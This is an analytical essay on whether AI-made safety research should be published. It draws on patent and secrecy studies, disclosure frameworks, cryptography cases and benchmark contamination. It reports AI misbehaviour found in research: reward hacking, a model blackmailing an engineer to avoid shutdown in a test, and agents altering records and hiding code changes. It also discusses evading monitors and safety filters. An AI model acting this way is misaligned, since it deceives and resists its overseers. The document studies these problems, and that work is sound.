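Disclosure did not cause companies to cut their research budgets. In an earlier version of the study by Hegde and colleagues, companies' research spending rose after the law by 4% for each standard deviation of extra delay they had faced in getting patents. *Patent Publication and the Market for Ideas* (Hegde and Luo, 2018) found that, after the law, biomedical inventors licensed their inventions about ten months sooner. But these inventors could still get a patent in return for disclosure, and a company that expects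 no patent might react differently to being required to publish.

### Inventions kept secret in the Second World War

In July 1940, Congress allowed the US Patent Office to order applicants to keep an invention secret if disclosure might harm public safety or defence. The applicant could not get a patent while the order lasted and had no right of appeal. From 1941, disclosing the invention could lead to two years in prison. The office issued about 11,200 orders, covering fields such as radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber. On 30 November 1945, it cancelled most of the orders still in force.

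Officials chose unusually important inventions for secrecy, so simply comparing secret patents with ordinary ones would hide the harm to later research. Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, instead used the mass cancellation of secrecy orders, which meant that an invention from 1940 could stay secret for five years but one from early 1945 only for months. Gross compared the secret patents from each year with others from the same field and year, then checked whether the difference changed as secrecy periods got shorter.

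Secret patents filed in 1945 by inventors outside the government's wartime research programme were nearly 15% more likely to be cited later than those filed in 1940. Patent citations from before 1947 are missing, so Gross also traced new technical words that first appeared in patent titles. Words from inventions kept secret for a long time also spread less in later patents.

Long secrecy seems to have reduced later work only temporarily. It mainly reduced citations by patents filed three or four years later, and the difference then faded. Gross interprets this as a missing generation of follow-on inventions, not as ideas that were permanently forgotten. The Celera result is less reassuring because the loss outlasted the restriction.

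Secrecy had no measurable effect on later citations of inventions by the government's research contractors. Contractors could ask permission to share a secret invention with approved people, especially military suppliers. This limited sharing may have preserved much of the follow-on work, but contractors also differed from other companies in other ways, such as having a guaranteed customer.

The orders also made companies less likely to patent in the same field afterwards. The effect grew with the share of a company's wartime applications in the field that became secret, and it lasted until at least 1960. Gross's estimates imply that a company with half its applications under secrecy became about 14 percentage points less likely to patent in the field in 1946–1950 than one with almost none. The companies may have kept inventing and relied on trade secrets, but Gross thinks they probably did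 less research, because the effect was larger for small companies, and large ones would have been more likely to change legal strategy.

DuPont's product catalogues suggest that secrecy was so costly for a business because it delayed new products. About a tenth of the new chemical terms from ordinary wartime patents appeared in the catalogues for 1944 and 1946, but almost none of the terms from secret patents did. By 1949 the difference was no longer significant. An inventor under a secrecy order could neither sell the invention freely nor stop others from developing it independently.

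This finding also supports opponents of a public-domain default. Secrecy orders reduced companies' chances of profiting from their inventions, and some companies left the field. A rule that made companies give away their safety research might have a similar effect on those that earn their income by selling it. A company that uses a safety method in its own models would be less affected, because it would still benefit from the method after making it public.

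The orders appear to have kept technology out of public view. Once they ended in 1945, new technical words from the secret patents became much more common in other patents and in books. Words from patents that officials had considered for secrecy but left public showed no such jump in books. But other wartime security measures were also in place, and word counts don't measure what foreign spies learned. Gross did not estimate the military value of the secrecy, so the study does not show whether it was worth the lost inventions.

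How officials handled the orders shows that a default can outlast its purpose. One of four agencies could impose secrecy alone, but all four had to agree to lift it, which took two to six months. They could lift an order if the enemy already had comparable technology, but one official described a tendency to "play it safe" and leave orders in place. In the records of the government's main wartime research office, only 311 of 4,837 orders were marked as lifted. Since 1951, US secrecy orders have expired after a year unless an agency renews them.

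### Patents and secrecy as barriers

The table separates the cases by what outsiders lacked. The percentages are not directly comparable, because the studies cover different fields and periods.

| Change | What outsiders lacked under the restriction | Effect on later research |
|---|---|---|
| Free licences for Cre-lox mice | The mice, and permission to use them | 47% more citations |
| Free licences for Oncomice | Mainly permission, since the Jackson Laboratory already supplied the mice | 27% more citations |
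| Reprints of German books | Affordable copies | 67% more citations |
| Celera's control of gene data | Free use of the data | 20–30% less research and product development |
| Patents on genes | Permission only | No important effect |
| Earlier publication of patent applications | Early knowledge of the invention | More and faster citations |
| Wartime secrecy orders | Knowledge of the invention | Fewer citations for several years |

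Restrictions did the most harm when they kept researchers from something they needed for the next step in their work. The gap between the two kinds of mice is consistent with this, although the sample included only 28 Cre-lox mice.

The Oncomouse result shows that a patent can also obstruct research by itself. Before the agreement, scientists could get Oncomice from the Jackson Laboratory without a licence, but they and their universities risked a lawsuit. Gene patents probably did less harm because they were enforced less. DuPont insisted on its licence, while most holders of gene patents seem to have left academic researchers alone.

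The effect of patents on later research also depends on the industry. Williams (2017), in *How Do Patents Affect Research Investments?*, reviewed studies of this effect, including one of patents that US courts had struck down. According to a summary by SSTI, a nonprofit that promotes innovation policy, later inventors built more on an invention after it lost its patent in computing, communications, electronics and medical instruments, but little more in drugs or chemicals. The increase was largest when a big company lost a patent, because small inventors then began building on the invention. An enforced patent on an AI safety method could therefore hold back later work, even though gene patents did not.

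Secrecy is usually a greater obstacle to later research than a patent. Researchers who read a patent can ask for a licence, look for a way around it or wait for it to expire, but they can do none of these with a result they have never heard of. Secrecy does leave outsiders free to use an idea they discover independently, which a patent would forbid.

For AI-made safety research, these cases suggest that disclosure would usually matter more than giving up legal rights, which US companies may not have. They also suggest that a paper alone is often not enough, since scientists could read about Cre-lox mice for years before they could easily get them.

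### Computing power and results that age quickly

None of these studies covers AI research, where some conditions are more favourable to openness. A laboratory has to breed and ship mice, but a company can give everyone a copy of its code and tests at almost no cost. Later work can also begin much sooner, since AI agents could build on a newly published method within days.

Sharing results could also prevent a lot of repeated work, since similar agents working on the same problem tend to try the same ideas. Publishing patents earlier reduced such repetition among human inventors, who probably differ from one another more than copies of one model do.

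But an AI researcher may have the code and still be unable to use it. The scientists who benefited from cheap German books already had the skills to use them and mainly lacked copies. University groups are in much the same position with experiments on small models, but the code alone isn't enough for them to use a method that requires a long training run on a production model, or to build on a finding about a model that its owner has never released.

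A release that only large developers can use would still be useful, because their models need to be safe. But it would do much less to bring in newcomers with different ideas, who accounted for most of the gain from the mice. To get that benefit, a public-domain default would need to come with computing time for outsiders or access to the models that companies studied.

Results also age much faster in AI. Mice that scientists had described by 1998 were still leading to new research in 2006, and the benefit of opening access to them grew over time. If a training method stays useful for one year before new models make it obsolete, a six-month embargo would remove half of its useful life. The same embargo on a mouse that stays useful for 12 years would remove about 4%.

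A safety method tuned to one model can lose its value when the company replaces that model. A record of which approaches failed, or a dataset of realistic situations in which models deceive people, could be useful for several generations of models, so a long delay in publishing it would do less damage. If a default allowed embargoes, it could set their length by the type of output.

Celera's history suggests that temporary control of information can be enough to attract private money. The company sequenced genes although everyone knew that the public project would release the same information within a few years. But it soon moved from selling data to developing drugs, so its original business did not last. A similar lead would be worth less to an AI company whose competitors could soon find the same method.

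## When does publishing a safety result help attackers or speed up AI capabilities?

The studies of mice, books and patents counted all later research as a gain, but publishing an AI safety result carries two risks, misuse and acceleration. A result that reveals a weakness helps people who want to exploit it. A method that makes models more reliable also makes them more useful, so companies may build very capable AI before anyone knows how to control it.

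Publishing a training method that stops reward hacking mostly risks speeding up AI capabilities. The method gives attackers little, but an agent that does what the user wants, instead of exploiting a flawed measure of success, is more useful for any long task, including AI research. Publishing a collection of disguised requests that get past a model's refusals helps attackers and does almost nothing for capabilities. Publishing a monitor that catches cheating agents carries both risks, because a company with a good monitor can trust its agents with more work, and anyone with a copy can practise evading it.

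Shevlane and Dafoe give an example of such evasion. Grover, a University of Washington system, could both write fake news articles and detect them. When its makers removed the articles the detector caught, the rest were harder to detect, unless the detector first trained on many of them.

Withholding a weakness keeps it from attackers who would not find it themselves, but withholding a method that makes models more reliable only slows down rivals, because the company can still use the method in its own models. Preventing acceleration is also a convenient reason for secrecy, since it coincides with the company's commercial interest. For example, Anthropic redacted METR's evidence because it could accelerate other developers, a reason that fits a safety concern and a business concern equally well.

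### The dispute over human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the main test case for whether publishing safety research speeds up AI capabilities. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind described it in 2017 as a way to train AI systems towards goals that people can recognise but cannot write down as a formula. In 2022, OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. ChatGPT, which used the same technique, came out later that year.

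Critics argue that safety researchers did the AI industry's most valuable product development when they created the technique. They say it made chatbots profitable, which started a race between companies and left less time for research on harder alignment problems.

Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the 2017 paper, defended the work in 2023 by arguing that the technique was simple enough that other people would probably have developed it soon. He argued that a delay might also have gained less time than it seems, because computing power would have kept growing and companies could have caught up quickly once they found a way to use it. Researchers also needed a working basic method before they could study harder problems, he said, such as supervising a model on tasks that people cannot judge.

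Both sides are guessing how long the industry would have taken to make the same advances without this research. If the research sped up the industry by only a few months, the critics have little reason to object. A speedup of several years could matter a great deal, although safety researchers would have spent those years studying weaker models.

A rule about publication would probably have changed little. The 2017 paper had been public for five years when ChatGPT started the commercial rush. OpenAI had helped to invent the technique and could have used it in ChatGPT even if nobody had published it. Keeping the paper secret might have slowed OpenAI's competitors, but it would also have kept the technique from alignment researchers elsewhere.

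The concern is stronger for methods that improve automated researchers. Tomašev and colleagues treat AI systems that do AI research as a special case because each improvement can help the system make the next one. A published method that makes research agents more reliable could speed up research within days at every company that runs them.

### When disclosure favours defenders

Shevlane and Dafoe's 2020 framework deals only with deliberate misuse. It compares how much a publication helps attackers with how much it helps defenders.

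How much publication helps attackers depends on whether they would get the knowledge anyway and whether they could use it. Those who gain most are skilled enough to apply a result but not to discover it, a range Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone." How much publication helps defenders also depends on whether a fix exists and how quickly it can reach everyone who needs it.

It is usually better to disclose flaws in ordinary software, at least after the maker has had time to prepare a fix. Programmers can often write one within weeks, and automatic updates deliver it. New flaws are also fairly easy to find, so attackers may already know about them. The case for disclosure is weaker for locks, which are harder to fix. In 2003, a researcher published a weakness in the master-key systems used in offices and hotels, and the only complete remedy was to replace the system in each building.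 The case for secrecy is stronger still in nuclear engineering, because knowing how to enrich uranium does not help anyone build better shelters against a nuclear attack.

Shevlane and Dafoe thought AI research was often closer to locks than to software. For example, criminals used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice on the telephone, exploiting people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which no software update can fix. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would harm security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing computer security research would. They left out other benefits of openness, such as scientific progress and public scrutiny of AI companies, which could still justify publication.

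Many AI safety results concern weaknesses in models, and some of these are easy to fix. If a model runs only on its developer's servers, the developer can add a filter and protect every user at once. If people have already downloaded the model, nobody can make them install a fix, as with locks. A weakness that comes from a common training technique may last until companies train new models. The same finding could therefore be safe to publish for one model and dangerous for another.

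### A rule for release

These considerations can be turned into a rule. Let *B* be the benefit of releasing a result and *H* the harm if attackers obtain it in a form they can use. Release the result if:

*B* > *H* × (chance that attackers obtain it if released − chance that they obtain it if withheld)

The table applies the rule to invented figures. The chance after release stays below 1 because attackers may overlook a result or be unable to use it.

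| Case | Chance if withheld | Chance if released | Cost of release | Benefit | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Attackers will probably get it anyway | 0.70 | 0.75 | 100 × 0.05 = 5 | 10 | Release |
| B. Attackers probably won't get it otherwise | 0.10 | 0.60 | 100 × 0.50 = 50 | 10 | Hold |
| B, after a fix removes 90% of the harm | 0.10 | 0.60 | 10 × 0.50 = 5 | 10 | Release |
| A, if defenders will probably get it anyway too | 0.70 | 0.75 | 100 × 0.05 = 5 | 3 | Hold |
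| A, if all other researchers hold back | 0.20 | 0.75 | 100 × 0.55 = 55 | 10 | Hold |

Attackers are more likely to end up with the result in case A than in case B, but in case A the release adds little to that chance. With these figures for benefit and harm, release is right whenever it raises attackers' chance of having the result by less than 0.10.

The third row shows why the speed of a fix matters. Holding a result for a few weeks while developers repair their models may be enough to make it safe to publish. The example assumes the benefit is still 10 after the fix, which would be true if most of it came from helping other research.

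Defenders may find a result without its release, just as supporters of release often point out that attackers would. If 70% of the benefit would have come about anyway, the benefit of release falls from 10 to 3, and release is no longer worthwhile. Shevlane and Dafoe note that the defenders are sometimes large technology companies, which are among the organisations most likely to find the result themselves.

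The last row concerns their advice to ignore the chance that another research group will publish the same thing. In 2019, OpenAI at first withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared misuse. Two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version, partly to show that holding back was futile. If every group publishes because it expects another group to, the result will come out. Suppose attackers have a 0.70 chance of getting a result, mainly because other researchers are likely to publish it, but only a 0.20 chance if every group holds back. Each group acting alone would then release it, although they would do better by agreeing to hold back.

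A public-domain default applies to many organisations at once, so its drafters should use the lower figure for all of them. They would still have to accept that companies and countries outside the rule may publish.

The rule is easiest to apply to results that could do little harm. If *H* is smaller than *B*, release is always right, because it cannot raise the attackers' chance of success by more than 1. Most methods for reducing sycophancy are probably in this group, at least as far as misuse is concerned. But if a result could contribute to a catastrophe, with *H* at 10,000 and *B* at 10, release is right only if it raises the attackers' chance by less than 0.001, and nobody can estimate such a small difference. Holding the result is sensible in such cases, because the holder can release it later but cannot take it back.

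Acceleration fits the rule less well, because the harm comes from ordinary competitors rather than attackers. One could replace the probability with the number of months a release brings dangerous AI forward. But people disagree about how much harm each month of acceleration does, and some think faster progress is good.

### How automated researchers change the calculation

Automated researchers make it more likely that someone else will find a withheld result. Suppose each group running them has a 5% chance of finding a particular weakness within a year. The chance that at least one group finds it is 40% with ten independent groups and 87% with 40. Most of these groups would not misuse the weakness, but some might publish it or fail to keep it secret.

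The groups are not really independent, because similar models tend to try the same ideas. If most companies' agents overlook a weakness, a company that finds it with a different approach may keep the result to itself for much longer.

A case from July 2026 shows how quickly two groups can converge on the same target. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that its researchers had used a model called Claude Mythos Preview to find a serious weakness in HAWK. HAWK was a candidate US standard for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. According to *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026), a separate team used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 to attack HAWK by a different mathematical route.

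The search was also fairly cheap. Anthropic's model worked for a total of 60 hours, at an estimated cost of about $100,000 (Willison, 2026). People mainly contributed by encouraging it to keep going and find something worth publishing. The Hacker News (2026) reports that they also set the direction and did extensive checking.

AI agents also help attackers use what others publish. An attacker who cannot program can now ask an agent to write the code that a paper leaves out, so withholding the code gives less protection than it once did. The Goldilocks zone has moved because more people can use results they could not have discovered, while the most capable attackers need publications less.

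In some fields, the need for practical skill is the last safeguard against misuse. Tomašev and colleagues note that many dangerous laboratory techniques used to require years of training, and that AI systems connected to automated laboratories could make that training unnecessary. They call the problem "fundamentally asymmetric" because AI can produce dangerous knowledge quickly and the spread of that knowledge may be irreversible. They also acknowledge that restricting access concentrates power and that wide access could help people find countermeasures sooner.

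These changes have opposite effects on the rule, so more automated research does not automatically strengthen the case for openness. In case B, rival agents might raise the chance that attackers get the withheld result from 0.10 to 0.55. If nothing else changed, release would add only 0.05 to the attackers' chance and would be worthwhile. But if attackers' own agents also raised their chance of using a published result from 0.60 to 0.90, release would add 0.35 and increase expected harm by 35, so the company should still withhold the result.

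Defenders have the same agents as attackers, but they usually have more to do. An attacker needs one weakness that works, while a defender has to test a fix, make sure it breaks nothing else and get everyone to install it. Agents speed up testing more than installation, which often depends on thousands of separate organisations.

### Anthropic's lattice-cryptography papers

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published mathematical results on lattice cryptography. *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) reports that Anthropic found them with unreleased Claude models. The papers are about encryption, not AI safety, but Anthropic faced the same choice about whether to release AI-made research that could help both attackers and defenders.

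Lattice cryptography hides secrets in grids with hundreds of dimensions, which are easy to navigate with a key but very hard without one. Two US standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, are based on it and should protect data even from future quantum computers. Anthropic's main result is a faster quantum attack on some of the mathematical problems behind these standards.

Anthropic gave the results to outside cryptographers two weeks before publication. Their group, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), published its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) on the same day as the papers. Newsroom America's *Anthropic Reports Advance in Lattice Cryptography, Says Current Security Systems Unaffected* (2026) describes CIRG as a newly formed panel of 21 experts. Anthropic also shared the results with the US government in advance, according to Matishak and Martin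 (2026), in *Feds*.

CIRG found no practical threat to the current standards. Against the smallest versions in use, the attack would need far more than 2<sup>1000</sup> quantum operations. Older attacks would need much less computing power, and even those are far out of reach. The new attack gains its advantage as the degree of each lattice component increases. The standards keep that degree fixed and add more components to increase security.

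The benefits were modest. Some of the other results strengthened the theory behind unstructured lattices, a slower alternative with fewer regular patterns for attackers to exploit. Anthropic said the results lowered its confidence in the long-term security of structured lattices, and the panel advised standards bodies to approve a wider range of systems. The panel expects a better attack in the near future, and users now have time to prepare for it.

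Under the release rule, this was a fairly easy case, since nobody can carry out the attack. The main risk is that somebody will improve it. The panel used AI models to optimise the attack and estimate the computing resources it would need. The panel also mentions recent, separate attacks on structured lattices that use OpenAI's refutation of a well-known assumption about how hard certain problems are. Attackers could use agents in the same way.

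Other experts could check the panel's verdict because the papers were public. Ryan (2026) agreed the next day that the results did not break lattice-based cryptography, in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, written for the security company Trail of Bits. The US agency NIST (2026) said on 3 December that it remained confident in the cryptography standards it is responsible for.

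The HAWK weakness was more serious, but nobody was using HAWK yet. Anthropic told its designers in June and published the attack in July, after sharing advance copies with government and industry. The designers then withdrew HAWK from the US standards process, according to *From HAWK Withdrawal to 7-Round AES* (2026). Publishing early removed the weakness with much less work than replacing an adopted standard would have taken.

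CIRG also asked AI companies to share what they had tried, which systems had resisted attack, and how much effort they had spent on each. A failed attack by a capable agent is evidence that a system is secure, and publishing it gives attackers little more than a list of approaches to skip. Companies could safely release many such results, though attackers might use a record of near misses to decide what to try next.

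### A discovery that stayed secret

In the same week, governments instead withheld details of discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. US agencies announced on 2 December that AI companies had privately disclosed the discoveries, but did not say which systems were affected. They described the threat as neither immediate nor widespread. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports a British official's confirmation that the discovery was new and valid and did not concern the systems in Anthropic's papers.

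Shevlane and Dafoe's criteria offer some support for withholding the details. Organisations can fix the problem by moving to the new standards, but adoption is slow. Matishak and Martin report that US agencies have until 2035 to finish the move, with a 2030 deadline for the encryption keys of their most important systems. Adversaries are also copying encrypted data now to read later, and updating a system cannot protect data they have already copied.

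But even a vague warning can hint at which systems are weak. On the day of the announcement, *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (Valsorda, 2026) inferred from the accompanying government guidance which family of widely used systems was probably weak. Attackers can read the same guidance and point their agents at those systems, while defenders have to decide what to replace first without knowing what is wrong.

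Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, argues that people panicked because the experts who could have explained the problem were silent. He wants the government to brief cryptographers and let them talk. He also argues that halting cryptographic research at AI companies would be unwise and ineffective. In an update on 7 December, he cites a Reuters report that the US National Security Agency had already ordered such a halt and proposed rules for future research. Outsiders cannot judge whether secrecy was right in this case, because they do not know how serious the weakness is.

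### Whom does a delay hold back?

Withholding a result delays only people who cannot get something similar elsewhere. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) presents a mathematical model of this problem for AI models that anyone could download. The same reasoning applies to research results.

When a company withholds something, sophisticated attackers and ordinary defenders each look for a substitute. They may develop one, buy access to one or wait for a rival to release one, and attackers may also steal the original. Commey assumes that each group succeeds at a constant rate, λ, so its average wait is 1/λ years. The chance that a group still has no substitute after *t* years is e<sup>−λt</sup>. If the withheld item has usefulness *q* to that group, releasing it immediately increases the group's expected benefit at that time by *q*e<sup>−λt</sup>.

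The table shows the gain after one year for three sets of assumptions.

| Assumption | Average wait, attackers | Average wait, defenders | Gain to attackers | Gain to defenders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers find substitutes slightly faster | 1.05 years | 1.43 years | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Defenders find substitutes much faster | 5 years | 0.67 years | 0.82 | 0.22 |
| Attackers are faster, but the release is five times as useful to them | 0.5 years | 2 years | 0.68 | 0.61 |

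In the first row, secrecy holds defenders back more than attackers. This could happen if the attackers are a government agency or a rich criminal group and the defenders are hospitals or volunteer programmers. In the second row, secrecy mainly delays attackers. The third row shows that speed is not the only factor, because a result may be much more useful for attack than for defence.

Commey treats opportunistic attackers separately. They have little skill or money and almost no chance of finding a substitute for a published result, so they gain nearly the full value of its release. Delaying publication therefore works best against them. This benefit is small when only experts could exploit a weakness, but it may be the strongest reason to wait when anybody could exploit it with an agent's help.

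Restrictions sometimes hold defenders back. After the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, its staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models. Safety filters blocked their requests because the records contained real attack commands, so the staff used GLM 5.2, an open model they could run themselves. The attackers had no such obstacle. This is only one incident, though, and it involved safety filters rather than withheld research.

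Giving defenders a result first helps only if they act on it before attackers find a substitute. If defenders take two years on average to deploy protection and attackers need three months to find a substitute, a one-year head start works only 11% of the time. Even an unlimited head start would not raise that figure much. If defenders need about five months and attackers about a year, the same one-year head start works about 70% of the time. A company that withholds a result to give defenders time should therefore be able to say what the defenders will do with it.

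Commey compared four release policies for an AI model across 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Keeping the model under the company's control was best in 18% of them, but this figure fell to 8% when the assumptions varied less and rose to 32% when they varied more. Nobody has measured most of the inputs, so these percentages are not probabilities. The comparison also includes options that research results lack, since a company can build safeguards into a model before releasing it but not into a mathematical proof or a description of a weakness.

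According to Commey, the UK's AI Security Institute found in July 2026 that the best open models performed about as well on cybersecurity tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If an agent built on a publicly available model finds a weakness, anyone with enough computing power may be able to run a comparable agent within about half a year. Keeping the weakness secret for that long is valuable if developers can fix it in weeks, but much less so if the fix will take ten years. Others may take longer to reproduce a result from an unreleased model.

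A company's decision about whether to publish may not match the public interest. Commey points out that a company keeps the profits from restricting access but does not bear all the losses of the defenders it excludes, so it may restrict too much. It may also release too much if openness attracts customers and the misuse harms other people. This is a reason not to let the company that holds a result be the only judge of whether it is too dangerous to publish.

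## What does publication do to safety tests?

Publishing a safety test can spoil it even if no attacker ever reads it. AI companies train their models on text from the web, so a published test may end up in the training data of the models it is meant to evaluate.

Suppose an agent writes 500 scenarios that tempt a model to lie, and its owner posts them online with the answers that count as honest. Other researchers copy the file into their code repositories, and people discuss the best scenarios in blog posts. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists both as common routes into training data. A company's web crawler collects some of these pages, and a model trained on them learns to predict their text, including the answers. Test items also get into the question-and-answer sets that developers use for later training, and some developers include them on purpose to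 raise their models' scores.

When someone later runs the test, the model can repeat answers it has seen. If it has memorised the answers to 200 of the test's 500 scenarios and is honest in 70% of the others, it passes 200 + 0.7 × 300 = 410 of the 500, or 82%. The model then appears to lie in 18% of such situations, when the true figure is 30%.

A leaked test of a dangerous skill, such as hacking, makes a model look more dangerous than it is, so a developer may take unnecessary precautions. A leaked honesty test makes a model look safer than it is, which may lead the developer to release a model that should have been held back.

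### How much tests leak

Most measurements of publication's effect come from tests of coding, mathematics and general knowledge. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks taken from public software projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that, for some tasks, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could all reproduce the original fix or details of the task description.

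*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four base models, which have not yet learned to act as assistants. The researchers gave each model a test question and let it keep writing after it had answered. Some models wrote out other questions and answers from the same test, and one reproduced a spelling mistake from the original. The researchers counted an item as leaked only if the model reproduced the whole question and answer. They then recalculated each model's average score on 20 tests, marking every leaked item wrong.

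| Base model | Leaked share of HumanEval, a programming test | Average score | Average with leaked items marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9% | 78.0 | 76.5 |
| Hy3-preview | 7% | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 74% | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96% | 85.2 | 68.6 |

ERNIE fell from first place to last. The final column probably understates what the models can do, since they might have solved some leaked items anyway.

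*LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) isolates the effect of exposure using 2,048 coding tasks that nobody could solve reliably without a private fact. Singh trained two versions of each model, each on the facts for a different half of the tasks, and compared their results on the same tasks. Exposure raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points, and it still helped after Singh reworded or restructured the tasks. But each fact appeared 64 times in training, so a test posted once might have less effect.

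*Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* reports that even a single copy of a mathematics test in the training data measurably affected small models. Further training on fresh text reduced the effect, and long answers were much harder to memorise than short ones. A safety test that scores whole conversations may therefore stay useful for longer after publication than a multiple-choice one.

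Safety filters, which screen requests to a model, also do much better on public tests than on new ones. According to *GuardNet* (2026), one filter scored perfectly on a test that overlapped with public data and zero on attacks it had not seen. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) found that another filter's accuracy fell from 91.0% on public prompts to 33.8% on 145 new ones. The new prompts were also subtler, which could explain part of the fall.

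The closest evidence on how publication affects tests of a model's own behaviour comes from deliberately training models on test-like scenarios. Anthropic had published a test in which a model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes training models on many similar scenarios with well-behaved responses. After this training, Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never resorted to blackmail in the test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on such scenarios. A model accidentally exposed to a published test in training could likewise mislead developers by behaving well on the test but not elsewhere.

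### Four ways to protect a test

The easiest protection is a canary string, a unique code that researchers put on pages containing test items so that developers can leave those pages out of training. BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, introduced the idea in 2022. *Reasons to care about canary strings* reports that GPT-4 could reproduce the BIG-bench code and that, years later, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 could too. Pages with the code were therefore in these models' training data, although some may have been articles about testing rather than test items.

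In a reply to the essay, a commenter with direct knowledge of Gemini says that Google filters by searching for the test questions themselves rather than the marker, which also catches copies that have lost the marker. The essay's author thinks developers should use both methods. Outsiders can rarely tell how well either one works. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (2024) found that only nine of 30 models came with enough published information to judge how much their training data overlapped with the tests.

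Standard filters also miss rewordings. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the published training data of the model Olmo 3. They found equivalents of every problem in one programming test and 76% of the problems in another. No single filter they tried, including those that OpenAI and Anthropic have described, removed more than 6.5% of the matches. Many of the matches are probably common exercises that nobody copied from the tests, so keeping the tests secret would not have kept them out of the training data.

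Keeping a test set private stops crawlers from collecting the items, but *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) identifies four other ways scores can be inflated. The model may have read the public documents the items are based on. It may already know the outcome of an event it is asked to predict. The items may follow a pattern that is common in its training data, or an agent may find the answers during the test, for example by searching the web. A developer also receives the questions whenever someone runs the test on its servers, so the tester has to trust the developer not to train on them.

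Holding back some of a test's items doesn't fully protect them if the rest are published. Spiesberger and colleagues trained models on reworded versions of half the items in a reasoning test. When these made up about four in every 10,000 training examples, the rate the researchers estimated for real training data, scores on the other half rose by 10 to 11 points. Scores on related tests mostly did not improve, so the models had got better at that test without getting much better at reasoning. The effect varied between tests, but publishing even a few sample scenarios could make scores on the private ones less reliable.

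Testers can also generate new items for each use, as the auditing tool Petri does, or make small changes to existing items to see how much a score depends on familiarity. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that two coding agents scored 13 and 16 points lower when researchers changed the requirements or starting code of 89 familiar tasks.

But if the generator is public, a developer can use it to produce unlimited practice material. Kutasov and colleagues did something similar when they had Claude write tens of thousands of scenarios resembling the blackmail test. New items from a familiar generator would not have revealed that the improvement was narrow. Testers found further problems by changing the situation. In a later study, Anthropic reported that agents in new simulated workplaces altered records and hid code changes.

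The remaining option is to publish the method and hold back the test items. Other researchers can then criticise the design and write their own version, which may be more informative than rerunning the original. They still cannot check the quality of the hidden items.

### Does writing about AI misbehaviour cause it?

Publication might also affect how models behave outside tests. *Consider keeping your threat models private* argues that describing how AI could cause harm may make AI systems more likely to cause that harm. A language model learns from its training data how an AI assistant typically acts, and much of what people write about AI describes it behaving badly.

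A 2025 experiment at Anthropic prompted the essay. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on invented documents that described Claude as prone to reward hacking but did not demonstrate the behaviour. In the largest model, the rate of reward hacking rose from 4.7% to 9.1%, while documents describing Claude as not prone to it lowered the rate to 3.5%. Realistic later training removed nearly all the increase in the most harmful behaviours, such as deception, but some smaller effects remained.

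In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. One used ordinary web text, and another used the same text with most discussion of AI removed. For the other two, they added invented documents, about 1% of the training data, that showed AI behaving badly in one case and well in the other. They then gave each model scenarios with one acceptable and one harmful choice.

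| Training data | Harmful choices, scenarios covered by the added documents | Harmful choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about AI behaving badly added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about AI behaving well added | 9% | 6% |

The harmful documents had a small effect on the scenarios they covered and none on others. After the later training that turns a base model into an assistant, the model trained on them chose the harmful option less often than the model trained on ordinary text. In some versions, however, adding such documents only near the end of the main training caused a lasting increase in harmful choices. The good documents had a larger effect that also lasted. After later training, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on them made harmful choices 9% of the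 time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text.

These were small models choosing between two written options, so the percentages do not measure how often a working agent would cause harm. But Kutasov and colleagues found a similar benefit in a more realistic test. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, combined with stories about admirable AI, reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

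Other evidence suggests such effects are fragile. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) used documents totalling 190 million tokens (words or parts of words) to teach a model a fictional charter for choosing trading ships. They then trained it on examples in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice. When the two conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. After the researchers changed 2% of these examples to favour profit, the model followed the charter only 13% of the time. Documents seem to matter most where later training leaves the right motive unclear, which is likely to happen in situations developers did not foresee.

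This is a weak case for withholding safety findings. Hu and colleagues used about 150 million tokens of harmful documents, equal to 15,000 papers of 10,000 tokens each, so one more paper would probably change little. Tice and colleagues removed nearly all discussion of AI, including science fiction, so their result does not show how much safety research contributes. Developers can also counteract harmful text by adding good examples, which worked better than removing discussion of AI and does not require secrecy.

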